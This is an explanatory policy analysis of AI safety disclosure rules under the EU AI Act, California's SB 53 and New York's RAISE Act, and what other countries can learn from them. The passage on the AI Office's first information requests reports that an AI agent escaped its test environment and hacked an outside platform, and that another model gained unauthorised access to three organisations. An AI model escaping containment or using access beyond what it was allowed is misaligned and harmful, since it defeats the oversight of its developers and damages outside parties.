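# What AI safety disclosures required by the EU, California and New York tell other countries

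## The three laws and what another government needs to know

The European Union, California and New York each have a law that requires developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models to write down how they look for serious dangers in those models, and what they find. The EU's AI Act has imposed these duties since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers publish some of these documents on their websites and send others only to a regulator.

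The models are available in far more countries than the laws cover. A student in Nairobi or a bank in Jakarta can use the same chatbot as someone in Paris, and the Kenyan and Indonesian governments have as much reason as the French one to ask whether it would help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. But they usually have no way to find out for themselves. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, computing power and some cooperation from the developer, and even rich governments are short of these. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The unit that holds those powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office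 Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 by 2030. Few other governments have anything like the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body with agreements to examine models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

EU lawyers call a state outside the Union a "third country". Here the term covers any state outside both the EU and the United States. Most such states cannot test the most capable models themselves, but reading developers' disclosures takes few resources. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. How much confidence they can get from documents written for someone else depends on which models the laws cover and who is entitled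 to see each document.

### Models, frameworks and system cards

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce and can be used in many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study whose recommendations SB 53 carries out, calls the most capable of these "frontier models". EU law uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean much the same thing as "foundation model".

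"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so all three laws count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. More operations have generally meant a more capable model, but the measure is rough, since a well-trained small model can be more dangerous than a poorly trained large one. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". The laws write these large numbers as powers of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times 10^25.

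The most important documents are frameworks and system cards. A framework sets out a developer's standing rules for severe risks across all its models, including which abilities would worry the company, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A system card covers one model and describes what the developer tested before release, the results and which safeguards it added. Readers need both, because a card's report that a model is below a danger threshold means little unless they know where the framework set that threshold.

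The leading developers were publishing both before any law required it. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature said it was making reporting compulsory partly because voluntary reporting was uneven. In California, and from January in New York, a developer has to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card that contains the required information meets this requirement. In the EU, by contrast, developers send the fullest account of a model, the Model Report, to the AI Office.

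### Who has to comply, and since when

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the legal publisher Chambers points out. These duties have two tiers. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The provider must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

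A model that meets that threshold is only presumed to belong in the upper tier. The Commission can also designate other models, according to its guidelines for providers (European Commission, 2025). An open-source licence does not exempt a developer from the upper tier's obligations.

The Act describes the upper-tier duties only broadly. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Those who don't sign must show it by other adequate means. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For the first year, the AI Office could do little more than talk to providers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to a model, impose fines and have a model withdrawn, though it still regards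 talks as the first step.

The EU has postponed part of the AI Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's law bases a developer's duties on the computing used to train its models and on its revenue. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. The weightier duties, including the framework and the summaries of risk assessments,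 apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53, but an amendment in March 2026 brought the two laws closer. It replaced New York's test for a large developer with California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The laws still differ in scope. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. SB 53 has no such territorial clause, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers outside California.

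| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Duties apply from | August 2, 2025; for models already on the market, August 2, 2027 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Enforcement from | August 2, 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
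| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Receives the filings | AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) |

The different thresholds affect what a developer must do. If a model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the EU presumes systemic risk and expects the full set of tests and reports, while the two states require nothing. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it must give the AI Office everything a large company would. In California, it can publish a page with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar items, without addressing catastrophic risk.

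Outsiders can't easily establish how many models fall on each side. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, takes its count from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three is from Anthropic or Google, probably because outsiders have to estimate most of these figures and can't do so for some models, so the count is better read as a minimum. New York's office has to publish a list of the large developers that have filed with it, which will at least remove the doubt about which companies are covered.

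A model may escape all three laws if its developer does not sell in the EU, has no presence in New York, and California cannot in practice enforce its law against it. People in other countries may then be using a capable model for which none of these laws led to any disclosure.

### Four readers

Under all three laws, developers owe their duties to the EU or to the state. Other countries can read what developers publish, but they have no standing if a disclosure is late, thin or wrong. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban protects readers abroad as well as in California, but only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban and expressly states that it creates no private right of action.

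The definitions partly reflect whom the drafters had in mind. Under the AI Act, a risk must have a significant impact on the Union market to count as systemic. The American definition of catastrophic risk has no territorial limit, so fifty-one deaths in Lagos would count just as they would in Albany. But it excludes risks from the lawful activity of the US federal government, which some foreign ministries might have wanted it to cover. CSIS notes that much the same companies, academics and civil society groups shaped the European and American rules, and that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

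How useful a document is to another country depends first on who is meant to receive it. The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports in California and New York, and the summary of training content in the EU. Firms that build products on a model get more technical material. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has to send them its documentation within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A government does not qualify for this documentation merely because its citizens use the model.

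Regulators receive the most information. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework and the Model Report, while Cal OES and the New York office get confidential summaries about models that companies use internally. All three receive incident reports.

Other governments are the fourth group of readers. None of the three laws gives them a right to request information, so by default they see only what the public sees. Anything more has to come from a regulator that is allowed and willing to share it, or from a developer that volunteers it.

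### What a third country has to find out

A government that wants to know whether a model is safe enough for its own hospitals, banks and schools needs answers to five questions.

1. What did the developer test for? Both states confine their laws to catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, by way of weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The EU adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists them. A government worried about an election would look in vain for a duty in the American laws. Even within the list the developer has latitude: according to the California Assembly Committee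 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

2. What was the result? "We tested for biological risk" is compatible with almost any finding. A useful answer gives the score, the level at which the developer would have worried, and some idea of how hard the testers tried, because a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability will make any model look harmless.

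3. Which safeguards were on? Testers can examine a model with its filters and trained refusals in place, or with as many as possible removed. The first kind of test shows what an ordinary user would meet, the second what a thief or a determined attacker might get. A reassuring result from one is no evidence about the other, and a government needs to know which it is looking at.

4. Is the version on sale locally the one that the developer tested? Models change after release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, but each developer's own framework describes how the company decides when a change is that large. Release also varies by place. GovAI, a research institute, reported in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026) that developers have sometimes held new models back from those markets or never released them there.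 Sometimes a government makes the difference: on June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, a US export control directive blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. A third country may therefore be reading about one model while its people use another.

5. Did the tests cover local languages and conditions? The state laws make developers list the languages that a model supports. They do not make them test it in those languages. If a developer lists Swahili and ran all its tests of refusals in English, a Kenyan official can't tell whether a request that the model turns down in English would also fail in Swahili. Conditions raise the same difficulty. An estimate of the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack depends on how quickly the victims can patch their systems, and a developer that had large American companies in mind may have assumed defences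 that a provincial hospital does not have.

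## The report that developers give the EU AI Office

A developer that has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the rules for the report in seven "measures", 7.1 to 7.7. The first five cover the report's contents, and the last two cover updates and delivery.

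### The framework

Under Measure 1.4, the developer must also give the AI Office its framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it.

In the framework, the developer divides risks into tiers, explains which level of risk it would accept and why, and outlines the safeguards a model would need at each tier. It also states when it runs quick checks between full assessments, who in the company is responsible for which risks, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in its decision to go ahead with a model.

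Developers set the acceptable level of risk themselves. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, still sees value in making them set it in advance, because they then can't adjust it when a release is near. Developers can revise the framework, but they must record every revision in a dated changelog and give reasons, so the AI Office would at least notice if a company had changed the level.

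In the framework, the developer must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions. The estimate would help a ministry decide whether to strengthen its hospitals' computer security this year or in three years.

At least once a year, the developer must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. Measure 1.4 covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention this assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for the list of lapses.

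### What goes into the Model Report

Under Measure 7.1, the developer gives a high-level description of the model's architecture, its training method and data, what it can do and how it tends to behave, and how it differs from the company's other models on the market. The developer also describes the versions on offer or in use, with any differences in their risks and safeguards, and how people use the model, including to build, oversee or test other models. The report also includes the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

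Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify in detail why it accepts the risks, including the safety margins it has allowed for error. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead, whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification. For example, a company might accept the risk from a model's knowledge of virology because a filter blocks nearly all dangerous questions. A widely shared trick for getting past the filter would be one such condition, and the company would have to revise the report if that happened.

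Measure 7.3, by far the longest of the seven measures, covers the evidence. The developer reports all evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks. For each test, it describes the tasks, the scoring, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across versions and, where possible, with human scores. It must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. It also reports what access and resources it gave its own testers and outsiders.

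Each relevant evaluation comes with at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must pick them at random, which stops it from showing only the five that look best. But if the model misunderstood its task in a tenth of the runs, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.9^5). Raising the chance to 95% would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must then supply "a sufficiently large number". The developer must also include the full record of a particular run if it matters for understanding a risk.

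Measure 7.3 also covers the safeguards and their limitations, and the security around the model, including the kinds of attacker it is meant to keep out. The developer also describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ in their abilities and behaviour, and which new safeguards it plans. The Code allows for these plans to change.

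Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. It must explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, how it met the Code's conditions for not using any. These reports would be the best check on the developer's own account, but the AI Office won't necessarily get them in full, because the developer must respect existing confidentiality agreements and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

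Measure 7.5 concerns developments that could change the risks from AI more widely. Examples are a new architecture that needs far less computing and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Developers monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble, so this change would weaken a safeguard.

Small and medium-sized companies must submit the same report but may give less detail to the extent that their size makes this necessary. A start-up's report may therefore be less detailed than Google's.

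### Delivery, updates and records

Developers submit these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The deadlines differ by document.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the developer confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
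| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of a confirmed update; at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Detailed records | On request |

A developer can use the extra 15 days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and the wider developments under Measure 7.5, but it need not include the test results. Europeans could therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees its test results.

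Developers may redact a Model Report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. US law would probably require an American company to redact information about tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the United States classifies much of that subject. The AI Office could therefore receive less information about some of the most serious risks than about lesser ones.

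The six-month rule applies to models that are among a developer's most capable on the market. Developers can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on every risk. They must update the report for any model when they have reason to think that its justification has been seriously weakened, for instance after a serious incident or when better tests cast doubt on the old results. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

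Measure 10.1 also requires the developer to keep records that it hands over only when the AI Office asks. These describe in detail the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations and the safeguards. The developer must keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

### What a third country could learn from the file

A Kenyan or Indonesian official has no right to read the report. The developer sometimes has to publish a summary, but EU law protects the rest as confidential.

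The report would clearly show what the developer tested for. Every signatory has to assess four risks, which CSET lists as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It must then look for others. The American laws leave out manipulation. But since the AI Act counts only risks to the EU, a developer could omit a danger that is serious only elsewhere, such as fraud aimed at a mobile payment system that few Europeans use.

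The test results would be the most valuable part of the file. An official with some technical help could use the scores, methods and samples to judge how hard the testers had tried. The official could also use the developer's own numbers to disagree with it about how much risk is acceptable. The required comparison would show which results depend on safeguards and what the model can do when testers draw out its full abilities.

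It is harder to tell whether the tested version is the one on sale in Nairobi. The developer has to describe its versions and how their safeguards differ, but the AI Act's "market" is the EU market, so the report might omit a version sold only in Africa or Asia. In September 2026 the Commission would not even tell journalists which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to the German outlet heise, as cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

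The file would help least with questions about local languages, because none of the seven measures requires results by language. If every sample from a test of refusals is in English, though, the test probably was too. The file would help the official more with questions about local conditions, because the developer has to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and name the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the developer assumed that victims of a cyberattack patch their systems quickly, a health ministry could check whether its own hospitals do.

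### Who has signed

The AI Office can count on receiving a Model Report only from companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the 21 will probably never file a Model Report, since the Commission expects the chapter to apply only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

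Meta has refused to sign the Code. It objected that the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. These absences may matter more in poorer countries than in Europe, because Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released models that anyone can download and run. A university in Dakar may well prefer one of those models to a paid subscription, and the AI Office may have no Model Report on the model it chooses.

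In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects companies that don't sign the Code of Practice to send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply with the AI Act. Signatories were likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

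### What the AI Office can demand

Three articles of the AI Act give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, powers over every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can therefore probably ask a non-signatory of the Code of Practice, such as Meta, for most of what a Model Report contains, including test results, methods and samples. It is less clear whether it could insist on a six-month development plan, which has little to do with whether a company is complying today. The bigger difference is that signatories have to hand over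 their reports around the time of release, whereas officials first have to work out what to ask a non-signatory, whose model may by then have been in use for months.

Article 92 allows the Office to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or by other means, including the source code. Before testing a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test for compliance only when the documents are insufficient, but it can also investigate systemic risks to the Union, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

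The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a company offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Cornelißen reports that on September 11, 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. A recall would be hard to miss from abroad, even if the evidence behind it stayed secret, but the model could remain on sale outside the EU.

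### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the letters in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure.

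Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not name the companies. She said some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A company that got no request may therefore have been more forthcoming.

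The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. This is probably why the headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) refers to the EU questioning dozens of companies after a series of incidents. Far fewer companies may have had to answer questions about severe risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links the requests to two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.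 These are the same subjects as in August, so the October news may have been about the same letters and not a second round.

Both companies have signed the Code, and Measures 7.3 and 7.4 already require their Model Reports to cover security and outside evaluation. If they had filed full reports, the AI Office should have had much of this information. The reports may have lacked detail, or the incidents may have raised questions outside their scope, because a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether the AI Act itself covers a model that escapes while the developer is still testing it.

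Nobody outside the Commission and the companies appears to know the companies' answers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that a request for information is not a public disclosure of findings. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. Other governments may hear about these steps before they hear anything about the model.

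### The staff who read the reports

More than 40 of the AI Office's 140-plus staff work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) takes this from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. The Next Web counted slightly fewer people, 36, in July, but the two figures may not cover the same posts. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler notes, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel any company to do so.

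These few dozen people have to read the reports and updates from every signatory with a model in the upper tier, pursue the companies that haven't signed, and investigate incidents. The Code doesn't require them to approve a Model Report before release. A company can release a model on the day it files the report, or up to three weeks earlier if it uses the extension. Other governments therefore can't assume that European officials have checked a model just because it is on the EU market.

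## What the EU rules make public

The AI Act itself requires developers to publish only one document about a general-purpose model, a summary of its training content. Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice contains the only requirement to publish anything about severe risks, and it applies only to companies that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

### Measure 10.2

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, developers are to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A developer may therefore not have to publish anything, and if it does, it can leave out whatever the public doesn't need for those purposes. The developer is the first to judge what is necessary. The measure gives no examples of when publication is necessary and sets no deadline.

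There is a good case for reading the condition broadly, because outside researchers can't check whether a filter works without knowing what it should block. The Code's recitals also recognise the importance of involving academics and civil society in understanding what models do. The condition covers assessing risks as well as reducing them, which gives researchers a stronger argument than artificialintelligenceact.eu's paraphrase, "when needed to reduce risks".

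A developer that prefers to publish little can say that the AI Office already has the full report. It can add that a risk must significantly affect the EU market to count as systemic, so a summary that would help only Kenyan hospitals isn't "necessary" under the Code.

The developer may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, though it can't redact the Model Report itself on those grounds. Measure 10.2 doesn't require developers to mark what they have removed or explain why.

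If a developer publishes a summary of a Model Report, the summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures.

| In the Model Report | Least that the public summary must contain |
|---|---|
| The model's design, versions and intended behaviour | Nothing specified |
| Why the developer accepts the risks, including safety margins | Nothing specified |
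| Full test results and methods | High-level description of the risk assessment results |
| At least five random samples from each relevant test | Nothing specified |
| Safeguards, their limitations, and security | High-level description of the safeguards and security, but not the limitations |
| Plans for the next six months | Nothing specified |
| Available reports from outside evaluators | Nothing specified |
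| Developments that affect AI risks more widely | Nothing specified |

A developer could probably meet the stated minimum for a "summarised version" of its report by writing that its model stayed below the company's threshold for each risk and that it has added filters and protected the model against theft. An official in Jakarta who read that summary would not learn how close the model came to a threshold, or whether the filters were on during the tests. One could argue, though, that a summarised version should mention all the main parts of the report.

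### The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer doesn't have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or a full risk assessment must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

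The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant quick benchmarks, though the developer can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the developer must know of no difference, such as a weaker filter, that could make the new model materially more dangerous.

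Suppose a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its best model. The small model scores 58% on a test of virology knowledge, compared with 64% for the large one, and scores lower on every other relevant benchmark too. It qualifies if the developer sees no new danger in it.

A flagship model that outscores all earlier ones will rarely qualify, so the exception mostly spares companies work on their lesser models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from August 2025, describes the exception as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on the frontier, but also as "pretty broad ranging". Most people in Nairobi may well use the cheaper model. The condition about known differences also gives them weak protection, because a difference in whether the small model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili will be unknown if nobody has tested for it.

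The developer applies the test itself. It has to justify its conclusion in the Model Report, where the AI Office can check it, but it doesn't have to tell the public that it has used the exception or name the reference model. If the developer publishes no summary, outsiders can't tell whether the model is exempt, the developer thought publication unnecessary, or it has broken its commitment. Exempt models don't need outside evaluators either, so there may be no independent report.

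The Code limits the exception. A newer model can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, so a company shouldn't be able to exempt a long series of models by comparing each with the last exempt one. If a reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. But a reference model from before July 2025 may have no Model Report, because the AI Act gives older models until August 2027 to comply.

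### The summary of training content

The duty to publish a summary of training content covers far more models than Measure 10.2 does, because it also applies to models below the threshold for systemic risk. Open-source developers and companies that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, also have to comply if they offer a model in the EU.

Developers use the AI Office's template for the summary to describe the size and type of the training data, list the main sources, and explain how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. For data collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

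Providers also use the template to describe the languages in the data, which may interest a third country most. If a summary doesn't mention Swahili, a Kenyan official has good reason to test the model in Swahili before a hospital relies on it. The list of domains is a weaker guide because small local sites may not be in the top 10%. Even a complete summary contains no safety test results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, treats the training-content summary as one of two ways EU rules might make companies more open. The other is a line in the Code that encourages companies to consider publishing the technical documentation they keep for regulators and business customers. According to the index, the Code only encourages this because the AI Act doesn't allow it to require publication.

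### The list of models and the AI Office's own publications

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Article sets no date for the first version, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

Even a list of names alone would help other governments, which now use outside estimates of computing power to guess which models the EU places in its upper tier. An Indonesian regulator, for example, could check whether the model its banks use is on the list and, if it is, ask the developer for a summary of the Model Report. If the model wasn't listed, the regulator would know not to assume that such a report exists. But the Act doesn't require the list to include risk levels or test results.

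The AI Office's publications are mostly about how to apply the rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses who inside a company should be responsible for severe risks and includes a detailed checklist. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. A ministry could use both when reading a company's framework or hiring its own testers, but neither assesses a particular model.

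### Asking the Commission for more

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that the EU institutions hold. The Commission has extended this right to people and organisations abroad, so a Kenyan official or university could ask it for a Model Report. Applicants don't have to say why they want a document. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court. Complaining to the European Ombudsman is cheaper, but only EU citizens, residents and organisations registered in the EU can do that.

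A request for a full Model Report would probably fail. The Regulation requires the Commission to refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission must also refuse if disclosure would harm public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. Under the Code, the AI Office will apply the AI Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, to what it receives.

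Being a friendly government wouldn't help an applicant much, because a document released under this law is in effect public. The Commission would therefore have to consider what a criminal could learn from it.

The EU courts also let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, including its files on cartels and mergers, without examining each document. The Commission may well claim the same presumption for Model Reports. The best precedent for an applicant is a 2020 case in which the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report, with some redactions, over the objections of the company PTC Therapeutics. The Court rejected a presumption that such reports are confidential. In a Model Report, a company also reports tests of its own product to a regulator. But the medicines agency had already finished its review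 and the drug was authorised, whereas the AI Office doesn't approve models and can open an investigation at any time.

The Commission must release any part of a document that none of these grounds covers, so narrower requests are more likely to succeed. An applicant could ask which models developers have notified as having systemic risk, or when the AI Office received the report on a certain model. The Commission might still call this information commercially sensitive, especially before a model's release, but that would be harder to argue once the model is on sale.

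### What signatories have published

OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* explicitly under the Code on May 28, 2026, and describes it as the public summary of its EU framework. The same text serves as OpenAI's framework under California law.

It defines three tiers of danger for several risks, which helps readers interpret a system card. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Much of this builds on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy from 2023.

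The most useful disclosure for a government worried about elections is about harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has no tiers for this risk. It thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than tests before release. That view seems to conflict with the Code, which requires model evaluations for every systemic risk a developer identifies.

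The summary also omits the full framework's compulsory estimate of when the company will reach a higher tier of risk. Under the summary, the company can skip a six-monthly update to a Model Report if the model's abilities haven't "materially changed". The Code allows this only if the model's behaviour and tools are also unchanged.

For individual models, OpenAI points readers to its system cards. It says that it "also" publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting, which suggests that a fuller document stays private. The framework does treat the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as two names for one document. If they were the same, the whole Model Report would be public, since California requires publication. The Code would allow that, and a developer may even deliver a Model Report to the AI Office through a public link. *Advancing responsible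 AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI posted two days before enforcement began, again cites system cards and the company's existing frameworks but doesn't mention a separate public summary for each model.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach. It released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and presented it as a response to SB 53. On its transparency page, last updated in July 2026, the company says the framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers harmful manipulation, which the California law leaves out, so Anthropic probably wrote it with the EU in mind as well.

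Anthropic's system cards contain safety test results, but its Risk Reports may be closer to what the AI Office sees. These reports describe how the company's systems could cause harm, what it does to prevent this, and why it has decided to continue developing and releasing them. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, and outside parties can review it. The company lists the reports among its voluntary commitments, not as summaries under the Code.

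Other companies had promised less before the Code became enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found that three had committed to publishing risk assessments on a continuing basis. Most only listed the risks they covered. Google DeepMind and xAI were among four developers that scored 10% for transparency. Measure 10.2 could make the most difference at companies like these, if the AI Office interprets "necessary" broadly.

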